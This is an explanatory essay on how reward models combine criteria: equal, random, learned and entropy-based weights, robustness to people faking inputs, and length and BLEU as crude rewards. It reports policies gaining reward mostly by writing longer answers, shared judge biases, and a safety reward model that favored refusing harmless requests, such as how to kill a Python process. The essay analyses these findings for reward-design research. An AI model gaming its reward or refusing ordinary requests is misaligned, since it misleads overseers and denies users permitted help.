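Developers train reward models on far more data than the psychologists had. Suppose a developer took one comparison for each of the 33,000 or so prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model and used them to fit weights for a checklist of ten criteria, which gives about 3,300 comparisons per weight. The approximation for regression applies only loosely to paired comparisons, but it suggests that estimation error would lose at most about 0.03 percent of the variance. With so much data, equal weights gain almost nothing by avoiding estimation error. They could tie with fitted weights if the criteria were about equally useful. Otherwise they would do worse, by an amount that depends on how flat the maximum is.

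The same calculation is misleading for the whole reward model. Its network may have billions of parameters, many more than there are comparisons, so by Dawes's rule nobody should fit it. But the network starts as a trained language model, so training doesn't have to estimate every parameter from the comparisons, and the parameter count is a poor guide to how much the network will overfit.

The comparisons also carry less information than the same number of independent ones would, because many come from the same annotators judging answers from the same few models. Collecting more of them reduces random error in the weights, but not errors the annotators share. If annotators prefer longer answers regardless of quality, a larger dataset estimates that preference more precisely. So if a checklist with equal weights matches a learned reward model, small samples are unlikely to be the reason. More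 likely, the criteria are good enough that their exact weights matter little, or the reward model has systematic errors that more data of the same kind would not remove.

### When people adapt to the formula

The studies of admissions and diagnosis relied on the people being assessed not adapting to the formula, a condition that rarely needed mentioning. Students who entered the Oregon program in 1964 could not have changed their college grades to suit Dawes's equal-weight sum, because he had not yet computed it. Once a formula is in use, people have a reason to change whatever it measures. Training also shifts a language model's answers toward what its scorer rewards, though through parameter updates rather than deliberate choice.

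The economists Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built this response into the choice of weights. In their model, a person receives a payment equal to a weighted sum of several behaviors. Changing a behavior by some amount costs the person half of c times the square of that amount, where c measures how hard the behavior is to fake. The person stops when the next small change would cost as much as it earns, so if the behaviors are separate,

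change in a behavior = its weight / c

Doubling a feature's weight doubles how much people fake it. It also doubles the points each unit of change adds, so faking adds the weight squared, divided by c, to the score. Suppose X has a c of 1 and Y has a c of 10. Faking then raises a person's score by 4.1 points under 2X + Y, but by only 1.4 under X + 2Y. The two formulas rank people similarly when nobody fakes, but they create very different incentives.

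Faking can make the ranking worse when some people find it easier than others, because the score then partly measures who is good at faking. If everyone finds it equally easy, all scores rise by the same amount and the order stays the same, although people may waste a lot of effort. Faking can even improve predictions if the people the formula is meant to find also fake most easily. The model leaves out changes that improve the outcome itself, as when a student raises a test score by learning the subject.

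Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a case where the most predictive of three behaviors was also the easiest to fake, and half the people could fake behavior ten times as easily as the rest. Ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 before people adapted and about 4,200 afterwards. Refitting it to the new behavior did not help, because people kept adapting and the weight on the most predictive behavior alternated between about 3 and about 0. A robust rule, whose weights accounted for expected faking, had an error of 6.9 after people adapted, but its error on the original data was 7.3, compared with 0.25 for regression.

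The simulation was an extreme case chosen to show how regression can fail. To study real behavior, the economists recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, Kenya, and installed an app that recorded their phone use, imitating the apps lenders use to decide on small loans. Participants received a fixed payment in some weeks, whatever they did, and in other weeks earned a randomly chosen amount for one behavior, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for each incoming call. This let the researchers measure how much people changed that behavior when paid to.

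Some behaviors were much easier to fake than others. The appendix to the 2026 version of the study (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight) gives a c of 0.03 for sending a text, 0.04 for receiving one, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. By the model's formula, paying one US cent per action would produce about 30 extra texts a week but only about two extra calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of faking ability also found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

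In the last part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had, for example, a high income. The researchers randomly assigned each person a standard rule or a robust one. The standard rule came from LASSO, a form of regression that drops weaker inputs. Some participants saw the exact weights and an earnings calculator, and others saw only the goal. The table below gives the two rules for income, in cents per action.

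| Behavior | Cost of faking (c) | Standard weight | Robust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls and cut the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters. The model's formula implies that a person would send about 11 fewer texts a week to look richer under the standard rule, and about three fewer under the robust rule.

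Björkegren and colleagues measured each rule's error as the typical gap between what it paid people and what it should have paid them given their actual characteristics. The errors given here are averages over all the characteristics they tested, including income, intelligence and marital status.

| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behavior | $3.66 | $3.74 |
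| Reward, weights kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, weights disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The standard rule was slightly better while people had no reason to adapt. Once they knew the weights, the robust rule's error was 11 percent lower than the standard rule's (p = 0.021). Compared with keeping the standard rule secret, disclosing it raised error by 23 percent, while using a disclosed robust rule raised error by 9.3 percent.

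These results are weaker than the simulation's, and less certain for any single characteristic. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage could easily be chance (p = 0.495). Phone use was a weak predictor of income to begin with, explaining about 3 percent of the variation. The model had also predicted an average error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, but the actual error was $4.64, so people faked less effectively than predicted.

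The experiment did not include an equal-weight rule. Equal weights would avoid estimation error but would not account for how easily people can fake each input. The flat maximum does not apply here, because it concerns how similarly two formulas rank people who do not change their behavior in response to the formulas.

In the researchers' simulations, leaving out the inputs that are easiest to fake made the rules harder to manipulate but sometimes less accurate, because some of those inputs were also informative. Reducing their weights worked better than removing them. Refitting a standard rule after each round of adaptation nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse.

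A robust rule needs estimates of faking costs, which took months of paid experiments in Kenya. As a cheaper substitute, Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for each behavior. The guesses correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, they calculated that a rule using the guesses would reduce the predicted error for income from $3.88 to $3.64, most of the way to the $3.59 with measured costs. For intelligence, the measured costs reduced the error by only about a cent, and the guesses made no difference.

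## Equal, random and learned weights over a list of rules

If the flat maximum holds for reward models, a developer who has scored an answer on several rules should lose little by averaging the scores. Testing this requires keeping the rule scores fixed and changing only the weights. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten safety rules.

### One network, ten rules

Li and colleagues began with a pool of 100 rules and picked ten with GPT-4's help. The paper's extended version, *ENCORE* (2025), gives the wording of the ten rules, under which an answer should, among other things, respect personal privacy, avoid derogatory language and condemn violence. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the answers in about 70,000 preference pairs from 0 to 1 on every rule. The researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter network with ten outputs to predict these ratings. The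 reward is a weighted sum of the outputs.

They compared weights on the safety part of RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs that each have a preferred answer. In 490 of the 740 safety pairs, the preferred answer refuses a harmful request. In the other 250, it helps with a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The table below gives pairwise accuracy in percent for two networks, which started from different existing reward models.

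| Scorer | First network, all pairs | First network, harmless requests | Second network, all pairs | Second network, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, started from a plain language model | 66.6 | 13.6 | 72.4 | 27.2 |
| Single score, started from a reward model | 82.7 | 60.0 | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| One rule picked at random | 76.4 | 53.6 | 78.1 | 56.0 |
| Ten rules, random weights | 84.2 | 65.3 | 80.6 | 51.2 |
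| Ten rules, equal weights | 85.5 | 70.4 | 77.7 | 42.0 |
| Ten rules, learned weights | 86.0 | 73.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Ten rules, entropy-based weights | 88.5 | 72.4 | 83.1 | unclear |

The first network's results are close to what the flat maximum predicts. The learned weights, which come from a small extra network, beat equal weights by half a point, or about four pairs out of 740. Random weights trail equal weights by 1.3 points. A single rule performs far worse, so having all ten rules matters more than weighting them well.

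Entropy-based weights do better than either. Entropy measures how evenly a rule's ratings spread over the possible values. If a share p of the ratings takes each value, then

entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all values)

weight is proportional to exp(−entropy / 2)

A rule's entropy is 0 if it always gets the same rating and log 10, or 2.3, if its ratings spread evenly over ten values. Each extra unit of entropy cuts a rule's weight by 39 percent relative to the others. Li and colleagues chose this formula because the rules with the highest entropy were the worst at picking the answer people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93 across the ten rules, and −0.89 when they used 20 rules and a smaller model as the rater.

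The paper also offers a proof that high-entropy rules deserve little weight, but it assumes that such a rule rates good answers no higher than bad ones. High entropy doesn't guarantee this, because a rule that ranked every answer perfectly could also spread its ratings evenly from 0 to 1. The link between entropy and accuracy is therefore an observation about these rules and raters, and a developer with other rules would need to check it.

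The gain over equal weights is 3 points, or about 22 pairs, and about 17 of those pairs come from one group of harmful requests called Do Not Answer. Wainer's remedy of dropping weak inputs recovers more than half of this gain while keeping the weights equal. When Li and colleagues kept the five rules with the lowest entropy and averaged them equally, accuracy was 87.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for five random rules.

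### Where the single score loses

The single-score model in the first row was trained on human choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. It was right on 84.5 to 99.3 percent of harmful requests, depending on the group, but on only 13.6 percent of harmless ones, where it usually scored the refusal higher. Its training pairs came from safety datasets, where the safer answer is often a refusal, and it seems to have learned to favor refusals in general.

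The ten-rule network is more fairly compared with the single-score model, which scored 82.7 percent, because both started from the same reward model, Skywork. Equal weights beat the single-score model by 2.8 points. The entire lead comes from harmless requests, where equal weights got about 26 more pairs right, but they got about five fewer right elsewhere. None of the ten rules rewards refusing as such, so a helpful answer to a harmless request can satisfy them all.

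The two models in this comparison differ in more than their weights. The single-score model learned from people's choices between answers, and the ten-rule network learned from a language model's ratings. The network's advantage could come from its ten separate rules, the ratings, or both.

### Why random weights can beat equal ones

On the second network, equal weights fell to 77.7 percent, below both random weights and the stronger single-score model. By the algebra of correlations, equal weights must beat random ones on average, but only under conditions that the experiment did not meet.

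It concerns the average over many random draws, and Li and colleagues made only three. It also concerns correlation, and two highly correlated scores can still differ in pairwise accuracy. If two scores are normally distributed with correlation r, they order a share arccos(r) / π of all pairs differently. At a correlation of 0.95, that is about 10 percent, or 74 of the 740 pairs. The gap between random and equal weights on the second network is only about 21 pairs, so two highly correlated sums could easily produce it.

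The algebra also requires standardized inputs, but Li and colleagues added up the network's raw outputs. With equal weights, a rule whose ratings vary widely moves the total more than one whose ratings cluster together. Ratings with high entropy usually vary more, and here they belonged to the least accurate rules, so equal weights probably gave the worst rules the most influence. Entropy-based weights would partly correct this, which may be another reason they did well.

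Finally, a higher score on each rule has to indicate a better answer. On harmless requests, equal weights picked the preferred answer in only 42 percent of pairs, worse than guessing. For example, a refusal to explain how to kill a Python process may score higher on a rule about condemning violence than a useful answer does. The same rule can then favor the preferred answer to a harmful request and the rejected answer to a harmless one, an interaction that no fixed set of weights can correct.

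The stronger single-score model had the opposite weakness. It got 78 percent of the harmless requests right but only 46.3 percent of the Do Not Answer pairs, where equal weights got 84.5 percent. The two scorers make very different mistakes, although their overall scores differ by less than two points.

Some of the figures for the second network are unreliable. The paper's group scores for entropy-based weights are identical to those for the five-rule average on the first network, and they imply an overall accuracy of 87.3 percent instead of the reported 83.1. The group scores for equal weights imply 76.7 percent instead of 77.7, which leaves the order unchanged.

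### Changing the weights during training

Several projects have trained the same policy with different weights, and most of them found small differences.

The policy in *Think-with-Rubrics* writes its own rubric before it answers. It is rewarded partly for meeting that rubric and partly for meeting the one supplied with the dataset. The average score on three tests of following instructions was 57.10 when the supplied rubric and the policy's own were weighted 5 to 3, 57.13 when they were weighted equally, and 57.88 when they were weighted 3 to 5. It was 56.81 with only the supplied rubric and 57.17 with only the policy's own. Giving hard rules twice the weight of principles, instead of equal weight, raised the average on two of these tests from 44.60 to 45.22, or about six prompts out of more than 800.

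Changing the list of criteria had a larger effect. Training normally rewards the policy for writing roughly ten criteria. Without this reward, the policy wrote an average of 4.5 criteria instead of 8.3 on one set of open-ended tasks, and the share of expert criteria that its answers met fell from 50.1 to 45.6 percent.

Agents that use software tools need rules about their actions as well as their words. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scored such agents on helpfulness and on the safety of their tool use, tool inputs and replies. It compared fixed weights, set by hand for each type of task, with weights that a language model wrote for each task. Across three models, the fixed weights changed safety by +0.1 to +3.0 points and performance on ordinary tool use by −1.0 to +0.8 points.

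The fixed weights were far from equal. For harmful requests, tool use had a weight of 3.0 and helpfulness 0, while for harmless ones tool use had 0.5 and helpfulness 3.0. The experiment suggests that writing new weights for every task adds little, but it does not test equal weights. Removing a whole dimension mattered more. Without the score for safe replies, safety fell by 12 points. Without the score for tool inputs, measured safety rose by 6.2 points but ordinary performance fell by 3.8.

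*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result on medical questions. A language model wrote a rubric for each question and labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Policies trained with these labels scored 37.2 percent on 1,000 test conversations, compared with 38.8 percent for policies trained without them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 percent. In a separate comparison, policies scored 35.9 percent when the model writing the rubrics had seen a reference answer and 32.0 percent when it had not.

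Gunjal and colleagues also compared two ways of combining the criteria. The first checked each criterion separately and added up the results, weighting essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and avoiding pitfalls at 0.9. The second gave the whole rubric to an LLM judge and asked for a single grade from 1 to 10. The single grade worked best overall. A judge that sees every criterion at once can let one serious error outweigh several small merits, which a fixed sum cannot do. But the reason for its grade is harder to inspect, and the researchers leave the choice of method to developers.

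### Moving weight toward unmet criteria

Fixed weights may do about equally well because none of them stays right for long. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, point out that a policy learns easy criteria, such as fluency, early in training and hard ones much later. Their method adjusts the weights for each group of eight answers:

1. It computes a reward for each answer with the original weights.
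2. For each criterion, it averages the eight answers' scores, with higher-reward answers counting more, and divides by the maximum score. The result, P, shows how nearly the better answers already meet the criterion.
3. It multiplies each original weight by (1 − P)², apart from a small constant that prevents zeros, and rescales the weights so that their total stays the same.

Suppose the better answers average 9 out of 10 on each of eight easy criteria and 5 out of 10 on a hard one. The multiplier is then 0.01 for each easy criterion and 0.25 for the hard one. If answer A leads answer B by half a point on every easy criterion and trails by three points on the hard one, A wins by one point under equal weights, but B wins clearly under the adjusted weights. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for a first-person role-play, and fixed weights favored a detailed, fluent answer that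 ignored that instruction.

Huang and colleagues trained three Qwen models with this method and with several fixed schemes. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks.

| Way of combining the criteria | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.82 | 49.98 | 54.42 |
| Veto for breaking a hard rule | 40.19 | 53.70 | 61.38 |
| Lowest criterion score | 40.59 | 53.96 | 61.30 |
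| Equal weights | 43.49 | 58.01 | 65.47 |
| Weights chosen by GPT-4o | 43.25 | 58.64 | 66.36 |
| Adjusted weights, starting from equal | 45.68 | 60.02 | 67.91 |
| Adjusted weights, starting from GPT-4o's | 45.25 | 59.96 | 68.86 |

GPT-4o's weights score within a point of equal weights on every model. The veto and the lowest-score rule do about 3 to 4 points worse than equal weights. A reward that depends only on the worst criterion doesn't rise when the other criteria improve.

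Weights adjusted during training beat the best fixed weights by 1.4 to 2.5 points. When the adjusted weights were computed once for the smallest model and then kept fixed, its average on four general benchmarks was 46.04, compared with 48.62 when the weights kept changing and 46.15 with equal weights. The gain therefore came from adjusting the weights as the policy improved, not from better starting weights.

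On general tasks, the share of answers that passed the hard criteria rose from 39.2 percent with fixed weights to 47.4 percent with this model, while the share that passed the easy criteria barely changed, from 88.6 to 88.2 percent. These results are consistent with the flat maximum, because that finding is about weights compared on one fixed set of answers. During training, the answers keep changing, and so does how much the policy can still learn from each criterion.

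### Weighting several judges

The clearest case for learned weights involves judges instead of rules. Developers often have several language models grade the same answers and take the mean. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, instead estimates how reliable each judge is, without any human labels. The method assumes that every answer has a hidden quality and that

P(rating is at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × quality − b)))

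Each judge has its own *a* and a separate *b* for each rating level *k*. A lenient judge has low values of *b*. A judge whose *a* is high gives clearly better ratings to better answers, while one whose *a* is near zero rates almost at random. The method alternates between estimating the qualities and estimating the judges until the two sets of estimates are consistent. A judge's influence on the final score grows roughly with the square of *a*.

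Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten models and compared each panel's combined scores with human ratings of summaries, dialogue responses and translations. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Method | Summaries, 50 items | Summaries, all 1,600 | Dialogue, 50 items | Dialogue, all 360 | Translations, 50 items | Translations, all 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
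| Mean without the judge that agrees least | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

AGORA beat the mean in at least 95 percent of the panels on every dataset, although the average gain never exceeded 0.027. Part of that gain comes from modeling leniency and sharing information between related qualities, such as coherence and relevance. On summaries, dropping the judge that agreed least with the others achieved about three quarters of the gain.

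Dawid-Skene, an older method, shows that estimating many parameters can hurt results when there are few items. It learns a full table of rating probabilities for each judge, which takes 20 free parameters on a five-point scale, compared with five for AGORA. It did worse than the mean on all three datasets with 50 items, but better on all three with all the items.

Ahn also estimates how much data learned weights need to beat the plain mean. Suppose five judges' ratings correlate 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with true quality, and their errors are independent. The best formula gives the strongest judge almost five times the weight of the weakest and explains 79.3 percent of the variance in quality, while the plain mean explains 74.4 percent. Even here the choice of weights makes fairly little difference, but the gap is large enough to be worth closing. By Ahn's approximation, learned weights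 have a 50 percent chance of beating the mean with 23 items and a 90 percent chance with 53. Simulations were less favorable to learned weights when there were few items. They won 47 percent of the time with 25 items and 96 percent with 100.

The number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the variation in reliability. If the judges' correlations ran only from 0.5 to 0.7, the same approximation would give about 92 items for an even chance and 212 for a 90 percent chance.

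This method infers reliability from agreement, so it cannot detect a bias that all the judges share. If every judge favors long answers, the one whose scores correlate most with length may look the most reliable.

### When weighting repays its cost

These results suggest that it makes sense for a developer with a list of rules to start by standardizing the scores and dropping rules that barely predict preferences. Both steps are easy, and they address the most likely reasons for equal weights to do badly. Estimating weights for the remaining rules is worthwhile if those rules still differ a lot in reliability and there is enough data to measure the difference. During training, updating the weights as the policy improves may be more useful than finding better fixed ones. None of the training experiments here compared equal weights with weights fitted to preference data, like those OpenAI fitted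 for its safety rules, so it is unclear how much such fitting would add.

The quality of the rule scores usually matters more than how they are weighted. On the first network in the safety experiment, switching between random, equal, learned and entropy-based weights changed accuracy by at most 4.3 points. Switching to the second network lowered equal-weight accuracy by 7.8 points, and starting the single-score model from an existing reward model raised its accuracy by 16 points. Even the equal-weight average depends on learning, because its ten scores come from a network trained on a much larger model's ratings.

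## Response length and word overlap as rewards

The safety rules in the last experiments had simple weights, but large language models supplied the scores. Length and word overlap are a harder test of crude scoring because the measurements themselves are simple.

### Training on length alone

Researchers noticed early that language models write longer answers after RLHF, and most dismissed this as a side effect. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length, using three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes on technical forums decided which answer was better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one when prompted for a good answer and the other when prompted for a bad one.

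Researchers first trained policies with seven billion parameters against ordinary reward models. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. Only 2 percent of the total reward gain remained on WebGPT, 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack. The rest came from writing longer answers. On WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before and after training had similar lengths, so the researchers repeated the test with a KL penalty three times as strong. The share that remained was then 15 percent on WebGPT, 19 percent on RLCD and 57 percent on Stack.

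Next they replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer at the target length scores 1, and an answer 50% shorter or longer scores 0.5, so extra length increases the reward only up to the target.

The table below shows how often simulated judges preferred each policy's answers to the starting model's, with average length in tokens in parentheses.

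| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Trained on a learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Trained on length | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Trained on length without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Each figure comes from 500 prompts and has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the length formula and the reward models effectively tied.

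### A good reward or a shared bias

The judges in this experiment were language models imitating human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that the judges may favor long answers. If the judges and the reward models shared that bias, a policy trained on length could win without giving better answers.

On Stack this may be the whole explanation, since picking the longest of eight answers did about as well as any training. It doesn't explain the results on WebGPT and RLCD, where picking the longest of eight gained almost nothing, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the policy trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty accounts for the difference. Repetition and padding are unlikely under the starting model, so the penalty discourages them, and the policy has to add length by writing more descriptive text. Without the penalty, answers in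 both settings grew much longer and most of the gain disappeared.

The length formula therefore worked by giving models that tended to answer too briefly a limited push toward longer answers. This result is poor evidence that length measures quality, but it counts more strongly against the reward models, which were trained on tens of thousands of comparisons and produced policies no better than the formula did.

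The reward models predicted the recorded preferences better than length alone. They agreed with the preferences in 61.5 percent of WebGPT pairs, 70 percent of Stack pairs and 80 percent of RLCD pairs, while always choosing the longer answer would have scored 55.7, 59.6 and 63.1 percent. But among eight answers to the same prompt, their scores had correlations of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 with length, so a policy could raise its reward just by writing more.

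Singhal and colleagues also trained reward models on data balanced so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, which suggests that the original model had learned little besides length. On Stack, it fell only to 61.9 percent, and a policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens. The judges preferred these to the standard policy's 257-token answers 57 percent of the time, so their bias toward length cannot have been overwhelming. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation with length.

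### Shortcuts in newer reward models

Length still affects reward models. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model 25 times on different samples of the data. Each answer pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five, so they could compare how well the model judged the same pair with and without having seen it in training.

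The reward model usually ranked unseen pairs correctly when people preferred the longer or more complex answer, but it often had to memorize pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Refusals followed the same pattern. A reward model can therefore do well on its training data while favoring length on new answers, and the answers a policy writes during training are always new. In one dataset, the strongest predictor of the reward model's performance was which language model had written each answer. These are associations, and the estimates are noisy because there were only five runs per unseen pair, but a larger reward model led to the same conclusions.

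Developers have tried to remove reward models' preference for length, and have sometimes overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often in either version.

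An older reward model did no better than chance on the short answers but usually chose the correct one when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that penalizing length during training can make a policy overconfident.

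Tests of reward models contain similar cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for shortcuts in RewardBench 2, a successor to the benchmark used for the safety rules. In one part of the benchmark, most of the features that best identified the rejected answer involved length or formatting. A reward model with the right length bias could be more accurate there without judging the content any better.

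### How BLEU scores an answer

BLEU compares an answer with one or more reference answers. For each length from one word to four, it computes the share of the answer's word sequences that also occur in the reference. These shares are called precisions, p1 to p4. A repeated sequence counts only as often as it appears in the reference, so an answer cannot score well by repeating one matching word. The score is

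BLEU = brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer.

| Answer | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 6/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.56 |
| the capital of France is Lyon | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.76 |
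| the capital of France | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The correct answer gets the lowest score because its words are in a different order, while the wrong answer differs from the reference in only one word. With several references, BLEU counts a word sequence up to the number of times it appears in the reference that contains it most, so more wordings of an answer can earn credit.

Word-overlap scores have a poor history as rewards. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts how researchers used them in the 2010s to train systems for translation, image captioning and summarization. Some of these systems learned to produce the right words in disfluent text. Scores that compare meaning reduced the problem, and learned reward models later became the usual choice.

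### Agreement with human choices

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried BLEU again on modern language models. They began with about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous language models a question and choose the better answer. Other language models wrote the references. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with the person's choice.

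| Scorer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Longer answer wins | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6 percent for the larger reward model instead of 77.6. Either way, BLEU with five references is within 4 points of both reward models, and each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. BLEU's 9-point lead over length is too large to be chance. Both the precisions and the brevity penalty contribute to that lead, since neither reached high agreement alone.

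BLEU does better here than in the example about Paris because the answers are longer and contain more facts and formatting. One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better answer shared the figure 6.1 billion and the two language headings with the reference, and scored 0.18 on BLEU, while the other answer scored 0.10.

Chang and colleagues also standardized BLEU and reward model scores and averaged them with equal weight. When BLEU used one reference response from Claude, this average agreed with human judgments more often than either score alone. Any gain from such averaging depends on the two scorers making different mistakes.

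On a larger sample of about 18,000 pairs, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Two correct solutions can use different notation, such as "1/2" and "0.5", which have no words in common. These results measure BLEU's agreement with people's choices, and Chang and colleagues did not train a policy on mathematics with BLEU.

### Training on BLEU

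Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts that had reference answers, about half of them written by people, and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained three models with GRPO, changing only the reward, and compared them with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the reference answers. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

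| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own instruction-tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

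For the Llama model, the researchers started from a version they had already fine-tuned on all 50,000 prompts, because the original could barely follow a conversation.

With BLEU as the reward, the larger Qwen model improved almost 90 percent as much as it did with the reward model. The smaller Qwen model improved about 60 percent as much. Llama improved slightly more with BLEU than with the reward model, although it gained little from either. Random rewards can improve some models' performance in mathematics, but they barely helped the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so BLEU's scores must have carried useful information.

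Longer answers do not seem to explain BLEU's results. On the larger Qwen model, training with BLEU produced answers averaging 686 tokens, compared with 554 for the reward model, so a judge biased toward length could have raised BLEU's score. But on Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model with answers about a quarter shorter. One pass of supervised fine-tuning produced the longest answers on both Qwen models and did worse than BLEU.

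Two annotators, who co-wrote the paper but had not seen the outputs before, also compared the answers of the two larger Qwen policies on 120 prompts. One rated the BLEU policy's answer at least as good in 67.5 percent of cases and the other in 52.5 percent. These figures count ties in BLEU's favor, so two equally good policies would give a figure above 50 percent. The annotators agreed only moderately, and the result is stronger evidence against a large loss of quality than against a small one.

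Chang and colleagues also checked the factual claims in the answers against web searches. The policy trained with BLEU scored 89.0 on one set of questions and 54.2 on another, compared with 87.0 and 50.5 for the one trained with the reward model. The two were level on a third set and nearly level on creative tasks, at 66.7 and 67.2, although each creative prompt had only one reference.

The results of training with BLEU as the reward depended heavily on the choice of prompts. With samples of 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model scored 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 after training on random ones and 33.4 after training on the easiest, which is slightly worse than no training. Prompt choice mattered less with the reward model. Using it to train the Qwen policies on the prompts where its scores were lowest changed their averages by less than a point.

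A separate test was less favorable to BLEU. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on 10,000 randomly drawn prompts. The larger model's average on five open-ended benchmarks rose from 11.6 to 31.6 with BLEU, 36.3 with supervised fine-tuning and 37.3 with a newer reward model, so BLEU achieved more than three quarters of the reward model's improvement. The three methods ranked the same way on the smaller model. Jiang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their results are compatible with the earlier ones, in which BLEU had done worse on random prompts.

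The equal-weight average of BLEU and the reward model agreed with people better than either did alone, but it did not produce a better policy. When trained on 1,000 hard prompts, the policy rewarded with the average scored 43.9, compared with 45.3 for BLEU alone and 44.1 for the reward model alone. These gaps are small enough to be chance.

### Where the knowledge sits

BLEU's formula contains no subject knowledge, so any information it uses about an answer's quality comes from the references. With references from a model of half a billion parameters, BLEU matched human preferences less often than a length count did. Using references from Claude or GPT-4o instead raised agreement by more than 11 points, several times the gap between BLEU and the reward models. Since the formula stayed the same, this gain came from better references, which compensated for the simplicity of the scorer.

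*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) tests a reward that uses no references and scores an answer by its word overlap with the user's instruction. An answer that simply repeats the instruction would get a perfect score. On two of four benchmarks, choosing the highest-scoring answer gave worse results as the number of candidates increased.

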